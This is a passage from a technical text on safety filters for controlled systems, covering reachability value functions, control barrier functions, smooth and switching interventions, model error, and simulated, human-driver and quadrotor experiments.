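The proof is by induction over time steps. By the recursion in the previous section, $V(s)$ is the larger of $h(s)$ and the worst safety value of the next state under the fallback action. If $V(s_t) \le 0$ at some step $t$, both quantities are at most 0. The system is therefore not in the failure set at step $t$, and the fallback action leads to a next state with $V \le 0$ under every allowed disturbance. The filter applies either the fallback action or a proposed action that has passed the same test, so $V(s_{t+1}) \le 0$. If the system starts in the safe set, then $V(s_0) \le 0$, and by induction $V(s_t) \le 0$ and $h(s_t) \le 0$ at every later step.

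The guarantee does not depend on how the task policy chose its action. It holds even if the policy is a neural network with random initial weights, changes after every trial, or is under an attacker's control. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety case for certification therefore does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when they update that controller.

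The proof depends on the starting state, the dynamics $f$, the disturbance limits $D$ and the function $V$, and it assumes that the filter reads the state correctly. An error in any of these can break the guarantee, and model error is the most common. The filter also enforces only what $h$ describes. An adversarial policy behind a perfect collision filter cannot cause a collision, but it can fly a drone to the wrong city or drain its battery unless $h$ also covers those failures.

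### The puck that always accelerates

The double integrator from the previous section shows the filter at work. The puck starts at rest at position 0, the limit is at position 5, and the task policy always proposes the maximum acceleration of 0.5. After $t$ seconds the speed is $v = 0.5t$ and the position is $x = 0.25t^2$, which equals $v^2$. Once the speed exceeds 0.5, the safety value is

$$V = x + v^2 - 5 = 2v^2 - 5$$

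$V$ reaches 0 after 3.16 seconds, when the puck is at position 2.5 and $v = \sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$. From here only full braking keeps $V$ from becoming positive, so the filter brakes. The puck travels another 2.5 units and stops at exactly 5, after a total of 6.32 seconds, even though the policy has proposed full acceleration throughout.

This calculation assumes that the filter checks continuously, but a real filter runs at fixed intervals. With a check every 0.1 seconds, it intervenes at 3.1 seconds, when $V$ is still −0.195, because one more step of acceleration would raise $V$ to 0.12. Many published filters skip the prediction in step 2 and switch to the fallback policy when the current value of $V$ reaches 0. Such a filter would allow the step at 3.1 seconds, and the puck would reach 5.12. A filter that tests only the current state therefore needs a margin at least as large as the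 amount $V$ can rise in one step.

### Abrupt switching and chattering

The same simulation shows the method's main practical weakness, which engineers call chattering. Because the filter brakes slightly early, the puck gains a little room, and at 4.3 seconds the filter passes a single step of full acceleration before braking again. At position 5 the puck never comes to rest. The fallback action pushes it back a little, which makes acceleration safe again, so the filter passes the policy's next two actions and overrules the two after that. The acceleration flips between 0.5 and −0.5 every 0.2 seconds for as long as the policy keeps pushing.

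The filter can cause jolts because it ignores the proposed action once it decides to intervene, and its fallback is usually an extreme action, such as full braking or full steering lock, chosen to lower $V$ fastest. Hobbs and colleagues note that these jolts can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) adds that the switching law is sensitive to errors in the computed gradient of $V$, which determines the fallback action.

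Some remedies keep the basic design. Once triggered, a latched filter keeps control until the system meets a separate release condition. The F-16 system, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. A filter can also gradually blend the policy's action with the safety controller's as the state nears the boundary of the safe set.

*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) takes a more general approach, using $V$ to work out the full set of actions that preserve safety in a given state. A filter then consists of a subset of these actions and a rule for moving the proposed action into that subset. If the rule picks the safe action nearest the proposed one instead of the safest action, a driver who brakes slightly too little gets slightly more braking, not an emergency stop. But when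 the puck is on the boundary of the safe set and moving towards the limit, full braking is the only safe action left, so a gentler response has to begin earlier.

### Limiting how fast V may rise

A smoother filter restricts how quickly the system may approach the boundary. In continuous time, the condition is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -\alpha V$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Inside the safe set $V$ is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and $V$ may rise, but more slowly the closer it is to 0. Solving the condition gives $V(t) \le V(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. If $V$ starts below 0, it can approach 0 but never cross it.

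At every moment, the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that meets the condition under the worst disturbance:

$$\min_{a \in A}\ \|a - a_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{d \in D}\ \nabla V(s) \cdot f(s,a,d) \le -\alpha V(s)$$

Wherever $V$ has a gradient, this problem has a solution in the safe set, because the fallback action can keep $V$ from rising and so meets any limit that is 0 or higher. In many mechanical systems the action enters the dynamics linearly, as a force or torque does. Without a disturbance, the permitted actions then lie on one side of a flat boundary. If each control also has a fixed minimum and maximum, the filter solves a quadratic program, which a small computer can finish within one control cycle.

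For the puck near the right-hand limit, the condition becomes

$$a \le -0.5 + \frac{\alpha\,(5 - x - v^2)}{2v}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the filter starts reducing the acceleration after 2.32 seconds, at position 1.34, and the reduction grows gradually from zero. The puck's speed peaks at about 1.28 instead of 1.58, and the braking never exceeds about 0.41. After 6.32 seconds, when the switching filter would have brought the puck to rest at 5, the puck is at about 4.92 and still moving slowly forward. It keeps approaching 5 without reaching it, and it does not chatter.

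The2 value of $\alpha$ sets the trade-off. With $\alpha = 10$, the filter waits until 3.06 seconds and brakes more sharply. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the behaviour approaches that of the least restrictive filter. With $\alpha = 0$, $V$ cannot rise at all, so a puck at rest at position 0 could not move, because every movement brings it closer to some limit. Choi and colleagues likewise point out that a filter that uses the optimal reachability controller everywhere never lets the system get closer to danger, even when the danger is far away.

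Hobbs and colleagues simulated a similar vehicle, which starts 1.75 units from an obstacle and whose controller always commands acceleration towards it. Their switching filter jumped from full acceleration to full braking. The filter that limits the rate of approach intervened gradually and was slightly more conservative.

### Control barrier functions

The rate limit comes from separate research on control barrier functions. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the field, introduces them as the counterpart of Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function resembles an energy that always decreases, and control engineers use it to prove that a system eventually settles where it should. They use a barrier function to prove that the system never leaves a given set.

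In the sign convention used here, a function $B$ is a control barrier function if the set where $B \le 0$ lies inside the constraint set and if, from every state in that set, some allowed action achieves

$$\nabla B(s) \cdot f(s,a) \le -\alpha B(s)$$

A filter can then solve the quadratic program with $B$ in place of $V$. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, give conditions under which the resulting controller is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the action changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state, which rules out jumps. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, prove a similar result for any filter of this flat-boundary form, provided the task policy is also Lipschitz continuous, since a policy that jumps can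 still make the filtered action jump.

Finding a valid $B$ is the hard part, and no general method exists. The constraint function $h$ seldom works as $B$. Near the right-hand limit, the puck's $h$ is $x - 5$, which changes at the rate $v$. The acceleration does not appear in this rate, so no action can satisfy the condition if the speed is already too high.

A designer who knows some physics might try $B = x + cv^2 - 5$ for a puck moving to the right, where $cv^2$ is the assumed stopping distance, and the mirror image for motion to the left. If the designer cautiously assumes half the real braking power, $c$ is 2. The function is then valid, but its safe set has an area of only 29.8, compared with 42.2 for the true safe set. If the designer assumes twice the real braking power, $c$ is 0.5. On the edge of the supposed safe set, the condition then requires a deceleration of 1, twice the puck's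 maximum, and the quadratic program has no solution. Choi and colleagues identify both problems in hand-designed barrier functions.

The correct constant is $c = 1$, which gives $V$ itself. This is true more generally. Choi and colleagues show that if $V$ is differentiable throughout the safe set, it is a valid barrier function for the largest possible set. For systems without a disturbance, the proof takes one line:

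$$\min_{a \in A}\ \nabla V(s) \cdot f(s,a)\ \le\ 0\ \le\ -\alpha V(s)$$

Barrier methods can therefore take the function they lack from reachability analysis and use it to enforce the constraint more gently.

### Control barrier-value functions

The remaining difficulty is that $V$ usually has kinks, where the condition on its gradient has no meaning. Choi and colleagues deal with this by building the rate limit into the definition of the function. Their control barrier-value function, with signs converted, is

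$$B_\alpha(s,t) = \sup_{\delta}\ \inf_{a(\cdot)}\ \max_{\tau \in [t,T]}\ e^{\alpha(\tau - t)}\, h(s_\tau)$$

$B_\alpha$ differs from the safety value function only in the weight $e^{\alpha(\tau - t)}$, which grows with time. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the system will come within 1 unit of failure, so that $h = -1$. This counts as −1 if it happens now and about −7.4 if it happens in two seconds, so a close call that far ahead hardly matters yet. The weight is always positive, so it cannot turn a violation into a safe value or the reverse. The set where $B_\alpha \le 0$ is therefore the same for every $\alpha$, and over a given time horizon it contains every state from which the controller can avoid failure.

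The function satisfies a variational inequality with one new term:

$$0 = \max\Big\{h - B_\alpha,\ \ \frac{\partial B_\alpha}{\partial t} + \min_{a \in A}\max_{d \in D}\ \nabla B_\alpha \cdot f(s,a,d) + \alpha B_\alpha\Big\}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the original equation. Choi and colleagues prove that $B_\alpha$ is its unique viscosity solution, so the grid methods of the previous section can compute it with the same amount of computation. When the action and the disturbance both enter the dynamics linearly, a quadratic program gives the corresponding control. They tested the method on a double integrator and a simple car model, and describe the resulting controller as less jerky than a switching filter and less conservative than the original reachability controller.

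### When the overruled policy is a person

The proof covers human drivers as well as neural networks, but people can notice and resent being overruled. Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, studied this with 83 volunteers in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. The volunteers drove a BMW around the Silverstone circuit and tried to overtake a slower Mazda. They failed if they left the track or hit the other car.

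The simulator does not reveal its equations of motion, so the filter could not use $\nabla V \cdot f$. The researchers instead trained a neural network to approximate $Q(s,a)$, the worst value $h$ will ever reach if the controller takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Their smooth filter applies the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

$$Q(s,a) \le \beta V(s), \qquad 0 \le \beta < 1$$

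This is the rate limit in discrete time. The researchers chose $\beta = 0.7$, so the safety margin $-V$ may shrink by at most 30% in one step, and the filter ran 30 times a second. The safest action has $Q = V$, which is at most $\beta V$ when $V$ is negative or zero, so some action always qualifies. When the researchers searched all possible actions for the nearest one that satisfied the condition, errors in the learned $Q$ led to too many failures. They therefore searched only along the line between the driver's action and the fallback policy's action, testing 2,000 candidates at each step.

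Each volunteer drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes under one of three conditions, then for five more minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the smooth filter, 29 had a last-resort filter that switched to the fallback policy at the boundary of the safe set, and 25 had no filter. Everyone heard beforehand that an AI system might assist them, which controlled for a placebo effect. Both filters used the same network for $Q$, so they differed only in how they intervened.

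| | Smooth filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The smooth filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter but changed the drivers' control inputs much less. Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures, and significantly fewer than drivers without a filter. They also reported feeling significantly more in control than drivers with the last-resort filter, and they rated the drive as smoother and more satisfying. Consistent with those ratings, jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was significantly lower with the smooth filter than with the last-resort one.

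The study did not find that smoothness made the drivers safer. The two filters did not differ significantly in failures, and none of the groups differed significantly in collisions with the other car. The last-resort group rated its assistant as less predictable than the unassisted group rated theirs, but this result deserves little weight because answers to the two questions meant to measure predictability were barely consistent. Their reliability score was 0.175, and the usual minimum is 0.7.

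Drivers may also have come to rely on the filter and learned less, a concern raised in the paper. In the last session, without a filter, lap times got worse in both groups that had used one, while the group that had never had one continued to improve. These differences were not statistically significant.

After trying the filter themselves, Oh, Lidard and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.7$. They then tested ten values from 0 to 0.9 with an automated driver. Higher values made the ride smoother but changed the driver's inputs more. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) identifies sudden interventions as a problem with the least restrictive filter and adopts the smooth version for a robot hand that turns objects between its fingers.

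### Does filtering cost performance?

Reinforcement learning researchers have often reported that a filter interferes with learning and lowers the reward a policy can reach. To see how this could happen, suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut worth 9 points, take a side aisle worth 5, or wait, which is worth 3. The shortcut is unsafe, so the filter replaces it with waiting. A policy trained without the filter learns to take the shortcut. When the filter is added at deployment, the policy proposes the shortcut every time and the robot waits, earning 3 points when it could have safely earned 5 in the side aisle.

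If the filter is instead present during training, the robot earns 3 points for proposing the shortcut and 5 for proposing the side aisle, so it learns to take the side aisle, which is the best safe choice. It can learn this without being told that the filter exists.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action the filter applies when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so that proposing $a$ earns the reward $r(s,\phi(s,a))$ and leads to whatever state $\phi(s,a)$ leads to. They call this the filtered Markov decision process. Their theorem makes three claims about it:

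- **Safety.** Every trajectory stays in the safe set throughout training, whichever learning algorithm produces the policies.
- **Convergence.** A learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
- **Optimality.** A policy that is optimal in the filtered process, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never violates the constraint. If the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered process, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

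The safety claim follows from the same induction as before. The convergence claim holds because the filter is a fixed function, so the filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards. The algorithm's existing proof therefore applies to it, provided the proof's other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold under the filter. Algorithms that train large neural networks generally have no convergence proof, so this part of the theorem guarantees nothing for them.

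The optimality proof depends on two properties that define what Oh and colleagues call a perfect filter. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions that are certain to keep the system in the safe set. A perfect filter always outputs an action from $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, and it leaves every action that is already in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ unchanged. As the policy runs through all possible proposals, the filter's outputs therefore run through exactly the safe actions, with none missing and none added. If $J(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$, it follows that

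$$\sup_{a \in A}\Big\{r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big]\Big\} = \sup_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(s') \mid s,a\big]\Big\}$$

The left side is the Bellman update for the filtered process, and the right side is the update for a learner that may choose only safe actions. The two updates are identical, and discounting makes them contractions, so they have the same unique solution. The best achievable reward is therefore the same in both problems.

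The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall. The delivery robot in the first section averages 9.99 for squeezing between the vans and 8 for the detour. A perfect filter would force it to take the detour, reducing its average reward by 1.99 per trip. This loss comes from the hard constraint, so no method that enforces the constraint can avoid it. The theorem also covers only the final result of learning. Oh and colleagues found in their experiments that filtered policies matched or exceeded the final reward of unfiltered ones, but they left the effect on learning speed to future work.

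### What a perfect filter requires

A perfect filter needs the exact boundary of the largest safe set. If the computed set is too small, the filter blocks safe actions. In the warehouse example, a filter that also rejected the side aisle would leave the robot with 3 points however long it trained. If the computed set is too large, the filter passes unsafe actions and the safety claim fails. A grid computation can approximate this boundary closely for systems with few state variables, but a neural network may make the set too small in some parts of the state space and too large in others.

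The filter's disturbance limits also have to be neither lower nor higher than the real ones. If an engineer adds a margin and protects a drone against gusts of 15 metres per second where none exceeds 10, the safety guarantee still holds but the optimality guarantee may not, because some of the actions the filter blocks would have been safe.

The theorem also assumes that the filter's output depends only on the current state and the proposed action, and that this rule never changes. A filter that engineers update during training as they learn more about the system does not meet these conditions. Neither does a latched filter, whose output depends on whether it has already triggered, unless the state includes that information.

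Smooth filters are not perfect in this sense either. With $\alpha = 1$, the filter slowed the puck well before braking was necessary, so it rejected safe actions. The filter in the racing study also rejects safe actions for any $\beta$ above 0. At $\beta = 0$ it passes every safe action, and the theorem applies if $Q$ is exact, but this setting gave the roughest ride in the tests with the automated driver.

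## When the model of the system is wrong

The proof in the previous section is about a model, and it applies to a real machine only if six conditions hold: the dynamics are correct, the real disturbance stays within the assumed bounds, the filter reads the state accurately, the control cycle is fast enough, the system starts inside the safe set, and $h$ describes every harm that matters. The table shows how one failure of each kind affects the puck. Unless the table says otherwise, the puck starts at rest at position 0, its task policy always proposes full acceleration, and the filter should stop it at 5.

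| Condition | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dynamics | The brakes deliver 0.4 instead of 0.5 | Stops at 5.63 |
| Correct disturbance bounds | The filter allows for gusts of 0.1, but a gust of 0.2 blows during braking | Stops at 5.93 |
| Accurate state | The position reading is 0.2 too low | Stops at 5.2 |
| Fast control cycle | The brakes respond 0.1 seconds late | Stops at 5.32 |
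| Safe starting state | The puck starts at position 4 with speed 2 | Stops at 8 |
| Complete constraint function | $h$ omits a post at position 4 | Hits the post at speed 1 |

A bad starting state or an incomplete $h$ causes a failure even if the model is perfect. In the quadrotor flights of Fisac and colleagues, for example, the constraint covered only the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres, so the safety analysis would not have counted a collision with a side wall as a failure. A separate on-board controller kept the vehicle steady sideways.

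### Acting on an estimate of the state

Few robots can measure their whole state directly. An estimator combines noisy measurements with a prediction of the motion to produce a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. An ordinary reachability filter looks up $V$ at the best estimate. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* tests this approach in simulations with deliberately heavy sensor noise. In one, a drone flies past an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres in the worst possible wind. The drone collided in 70.8% of 2,000 flights because the filter typically intervened only 0.78 metres from the obstacle's centre.

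The paper's remedy adds the uncertainty to the state, which takes the drone's model from six variables to nine. The failure set then expands as the uncertainty grows, and the analysis treats corrections to the estimate from new measurements as a bounded disturbance. With a margin of two standard deviations, 1.55% of the flights ended in a collision, and with three, none did. A simpler filter with a fixed margin, large enough for the highest uncertainty considered, also prevented every collision, but it kept the drone an average of 0.79 metres from the obstacle's edge, compared with 0.49 for the adaptive filter.

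The guarantee is now probabilistic. With three standard deviations, the drone has at least a 98.9% probability of being outside the failure set at any given moment, provided that the estimation errors are normally distributed and the estimator does not understate their size. This does not bound the probability of a collision at some point during the flight. The filter can also become much more cautious. In a simulated pursuit between two vehicles, the unsafe region was on average 14 to 37 times larger than with perfect measurements, and the filter intervened in at least 91% of runs.

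### Weak brakes and robust safe sets

Suppose the puck's braking deceleration is 0.5 in the model but only 0.4 in reality. The filter applies full braking from position 2.5, where $v^2 = 2.5$, which is too late for the weaker brakes. The puck needs $2.5/(2 \times 0.4) = 3.125$ more units to stop, so it passes the limit at a speed of 0.71 and stops at about 5.63.

An engineer who is unsure of the brakes can treat the possible error in the modeled acceleration as a disturbance of up to 0.1, like the gusts in the earlier double-integrator example. This bound covers weak brakes, a slope, a gust or any combination of causes that changes the acceleration by at most 0.1. The filter now starts braking at position 2.22 and a speed of 1.49, and the puck with weak brakes stops exactly at position 5.

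This restores the guarantee but, as with the gusts, shrinks the safe set by about 11%. For a general bound $\bar{d}$ below 0.5, the area is

$$\frac{40\sqrt{10}}{3}\,\sqrt{1 - 2\bar{d}}$$

A bound of 0.2 therefore removes 23% of the original area, and a bound of 0.4 removes 55%. The highest safe speed also falls, from 3.16 with no disturbance to 1.41 with a bound of 0.4. A wider bound protects against more errors but also rules out more of the useful actions the task policy might take.

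Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, show both sides of this trade-off with a simulated car that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The car's real speed is 2.0 metres per second. If the filter assumes a speed of 1.8 metres per second, the car turns too late and hits the obstacle. If the filter allows for any speed from 1.2 to 2.4 metres per second, the car avoids the obstacle but turns so early that it misses the goal. When the filter starts with this wide range and narrows it as data arrive, the car avoids the obstacle and reaches the goal.

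The model's error also shows up in the puck's motion. On the boundary of the safe set, full braking should hold $V = x + v^2 - 5$ constant. With the weak brakes, $V$ rises at a rate of $v + 2v \times (-0.4) = 0.2v$. A system can detect this error by comparing predicted and observed motion, ideally during gentle braking far from the limit.

### Learning the disturbance from data

Fisac and colleagues built their framework around comparing the model's predictions with measurements. They treat the model error as an unknown function $d(s)$, which takes the same value whenever the system returns to state $s$. At each visited state, the system subtracts the predicted rate of change from the measured one. If the model predicts an acceleration of −0.5 and the sensors measure −0.4, the measured value of $d(s)$ is 0.1.

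A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from scattered measurements, extends these results to states the system has not visited. It assumes that nearby states have similar disturbances, and it gives an estimate $\bar{d}(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ for every state. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from them. For a disturbance with one component, the bound is

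$$\hat{D}(s) = \big[\,\bar{d}(s) - z\,\sigma(s),\ \ \bar{d}(s) + z\,\sigma(s)\,\big]$$

The engineer chooses a probability $p$, which determines $z$. The experiments used $p = 0.95, which gives a $z$ of about 1.96. If the estimate for the puck's brakes is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the bound runs from about 0.06 to 0.14, so the safe set has to allow for a deceleration of only 0.36. The computer then solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation as before, but with a disturbance bound that varies by state. The new safe set can be larger or smaller than the old one.

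This computation can take seconds or minutes, and new measurements may contradict the bound in the meantime. The filter therefore also tracks the probability that the bound is correct at the current state, given all the data so far:

$$\lambda(s) = P\big(d(s) \in \hat{D}(s) \mid \text{data}\big)$$

The filter passes the task policy's action only if $V(s) < 0$ and the confidence $\lambda(s)$ is above a threshold $\lambda_0$. Otherwise it applies the fallback action. Right after a recomputation, $\lambda$ equals $p$ everywhere. $\lambda$ then falls where new measurements cluster near or beyond the edge of the bound, so the filter can intervene deep inside the computed safe set if the model no longer fits the measurements. The task policy regains control once confidence recovers. If $\lambda_0$ is close to $p$, small deviations trigger the fallback. A low $\lambda_0$ gives the task policy more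 freedom but raises the chance that the real disturbance leaves the bound before the filter reacts.

Model error is also a reason to accept an abrupt fallback. An action that only just keeps $V$ from rising in the model may let it rise on the real system, so Fisac and colleagues chose the action that lowers $V$ fastest according to the model.

### What the probability refers to

The framework relies on a theorem that requires the disturbance bound to hold only on a single level surface of $V$. For any $c \le 0$, the set of states with $V \le c$ is controlled invariant under the assumed disturbances, and a continuous trajectory can leave it only through the surface where $V = c$. If the real disturbance is within the bound at every state on that surface, the fallback policy keeps the system in the set, even if the model is wrong elsewhere.

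The filter can therefore use a stronger test than $\lambda$. Let $\gamma(s)$ be the probability that the bound holds across at least one whole surface $V = c$, with $c$ between the current $V(s)$ and 0. If the filter switches to the fallback policy as soon as $\gamma$ falls to a threshold $\gamma_0$, the system stays safe for all future time with probability at least $\gamma_0$. However, $\gamma$ is hard to compute because it requires a joint probability over many states at once. Fisac and colleagues report that the numerical methods available to them could handle only about 25 points efficiently. They suggest a lower bound that is easier to compute, which checks about 25 points on each surface separately and keeps the highest probability.

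The flights used $\lambda$, which supports the much weaker claim that, at the current state, the fallback action will keep $V$ from rising with probability at least $\lambda_0$. This does not give an upper limit on the probability of a crash during the flight. If the bound held with 95% probability at each of 25 independent points, it would hold at all of them only 28% of the time. Disturbances at neighbouring states are similar, so the real figure would be higher, but it could still be well below 95%.

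Both probabilities also depend on the Gaussian process's assumptions about how smoothly the disturbance varies. A disturbance that changes over time violates the assumption that $d$ depends only on the state. For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input, so that old measurements have less influence.

### The quadrotor experiments

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on the vertical motion of two quadrotors. The state was altitude and vertical speed, and $d$ was an unknown vertical acceleration. A motion-capture system measured the state, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of errors in state estimation.

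In the first experiment, a quadrotor began in mid-air with every weight in its learned controller set to zero. It had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The safe set assumed a fixed disturbance of up to 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction, and the team left model learning and the confidence check switched off. The controller first let the vehicle fall. At the boundary of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor hovered just above the floor. It chattered there for a while, with the learning algorithm gaining control only for brief moments. The vehicle never crashed, and after about 40 seconds the learned controller managed to climb. After 60 seconds it roughly followed the target altitude.

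The filter slowed learning at first because measurements taken while it was in control gave no information about how the learned controller's own commands would have worked. This especially affected the algorithm because it learned only from its current policy's behaviour.

In the second experiment, the quadrotor started with a hand-tuned controller and updated its safe set during flight. After ten seconds, it used its measurements to compute a new disturbance bound and safe set, which took about two seconds. The new set was too large because the data were still sparse. When the vehicle measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, confidence in the bound fell, and the filter repeatedly stopped the quadrotor from following the target down towards the floor. This confidence check protected the vehicle while its safe set was wrong. A further update, based on 20 seconds of data,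 produced a set between the first two in size, and the quadrotor resumed its task with no more interventions due to low confidence.

The third experiment added a disturbance that the designers had left out of the model. A lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path with an assumed disturbance of up to 2 metres per second squared. After about 45 seconds, the team switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The quadrotor used some of its thrust to stay level and in place, which disturbed its vertical motion, especially near the floor. It repeatedly struck the ground without the confidence check, but with the check it detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

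The comparison shows that the check can work when the assumed bound fails, but not how often it would. The local guarantee does not ensure this result either. The vehicle could retreat because the fan's effect weakened with height. If the disturbance had been equally strong everywhere, the vehicle would have had no safer region to retreat to.

### Recomputing the safe set during operation

If the dynamics, the actuator limits, the constraints or the disturbance bounds change during operation, the robot needs a new $V$ quickly.

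For small systems, a grid solver can now recompute $V$ continuously. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a pursuit problem with three state variables in 9 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, and about 66 times a second on a small computer made for robots. With four variables, a solution takes 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable, but 0.22 seconds at 51 points per variable, which is too slow for most control loops. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) proposes starting from a neural network's approximation of $V$ and correcting it online with the reachability equation.

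Speed helps only if the robot has information about what has changed. In Weekly and Bayen's demonstration, six simulated drones respond to wildfires in shifting wind, but the program has access to the wind conditions everywhere. A real robot has to infer such a change from its own measurements, so the guarantee depends on how good that inference is.

*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) computes the safe set from recorded trajectories without fitting a model. At each state, it assumes the worst dynamics consistent with those trajectories and with a known limit on how quickly the dynamics can change between states. For example, if the puck's brakes deliver 0.45 at speed 1 and their strength can change by at most 0.05 per unit of speed, they must deliver at least 0.40 at speed 2. The paper proves that the resulting safe set never includes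 an unsafe state. The set can grow as the robot safely collects more data. Unlike the guarantee from a Gaussian process, this one is not probabilistic, but it fails if the assumed limit on the rate of change is too low.

Shih and colleagues instead assume that the form of the dynamics is known and only a few numbers, such as the mass a robot arm is carrying, are uncertain. Before deployment, they train a fallback policy that takes the mass as an input. During operation, the program maintains a set of plausible masses, simulates the fallback policy with each one, and uses the worst outcome as the safety value. If the set is finite and includes the true mass, this method never overestimates safety within the simulated period. But a real mass can take any value, so the program can test only a sample, and this guarantee no longer applies.

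The researchers ran 200 simulated trials in each setting, comparing the method with a safe set based on a fixed and often wrong estimate of the mass. From random starting states, the two did about equally well. From difficult starting states, at the larger of the two levels of uncertainty tested, updating the estimate raised the share of trials without a collision from 85% to 99.5% for a two-link arm and from 27.5% to 39.5% for a three-link arm. The three-link arm's low success rate probably reflects a weak fallback policy. Adding damping to the joints raised the rate to 87%, which the researchers attribute to the policy being easier to learn.

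### Preparing safe sets in advance

Another approach is to compute the safe sets for many possible conditions in advance and select the right one during operation. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, treat quantities such as the wind limit or the available steering as extra state variables that stay constant. One neural network then approximates $V$ for every combination of these values, and the filter can switch to a different safe set by changing the network's inputs. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) does the same for tyre grip, disturbance size and the shape of a race track. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), the disturbance is a person near the robot, and the inputs describe the person's possible actions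 and how well a model currently predicts them. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, use a network that takes the layout of obstacles as input and add a statistical test that gives a probabilistic guarantee for the result.

Borquez and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of one vehicle chasing another. Partway through, an engine failure cuts the fleeing vehicle's maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second, which makes its current state unsafe when it was safe a moment earlier. A filter that still uses the old safe set lets the fleeing vehicle continue towards its goal, and the two collide. The updated filter turns the vehicle away at once, and the two narrowly miss each other because the engine recovers in time.

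The updated filter could not guarantee safety during the failure, because $V$ was already positive. The puck has the same problem if its brakes weaken while it is at position 1 with speed 2, because it will then pass the limit even if the filter is updated immediately. To guarantee safety through a sudden failure, the engineer has to allow for it in the safe set from the start and accept a smaller set.

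Gradual change causes a related problem when each precomputed safe set assumes that current conditions will last. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) simulated a drone flying between tall buildings, where the wind grew stronger towards the ground. A filter that always chose the safe set for the current wind let the drone descend into wind it could not handle, and 96% of 50 flights violated the constraint. A filter that assumed the strongest wind everywhere had no violations, but the drone often never left its starting area.

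Their solution uses the rate at which the wind increases along the drone's path. If the wind is now 4 metres per second, can reach 10, and is rising by 2 metres per second every second, the drone has three seconds to get back to a region where it can withstand the maximum. In the simulation, this region was the airspace above the buildings. The precomputed safe sets assume that the wind limit keeps rising at the measured rate until it reaches the maximum. With safe sets computed on a grid, 2% of flights had a violation, and the drone came closer to its goals than with either of the other filters. When a neural network approximated the safe sets, 34% of flights had a violation, compared with 90% for a similar approximation that assumed constant wind. Tonkens and colleagues attribute most of the remaining violations to errors in the network.

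They also flew a small real drone between stacked boxes, but simulated the wind by altering the position data sent to the controller. The drone completed all five flights with the new filter and crashed in four of five with the filter that assumed constant wind. To guarantee safety, the new filter would always have to assume the fastest possible increase in wind, which they considered too restrictive, so the tested version used recent measurements instead. In the simulations, these measurements arrived four times a second while the controller acted 40 times a second, so a sudden change in the wind could go unnoticed for up to ten control steps.

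## Why exact computation stops at about six dimensions

A grid stores one number for every combination of state-variable values. With 100 grid points per variable, each extra variable multiplies the memory by 100. The table assumes 4 bytes per number. The times for four or more variables are extrapolated from Weekly and Bayen's graphics-card solver, which takes 0.22 seconds for four variables at 51 points each. The extrapolation assumes that the time per grid point and step stays the same.

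| State variables | Grid points | Memory for $V$ | Time for one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10^6$ | 4 megabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | $10^8$ | 400 megabytes | 6 seconds |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 4 terabytes | 18 hours |
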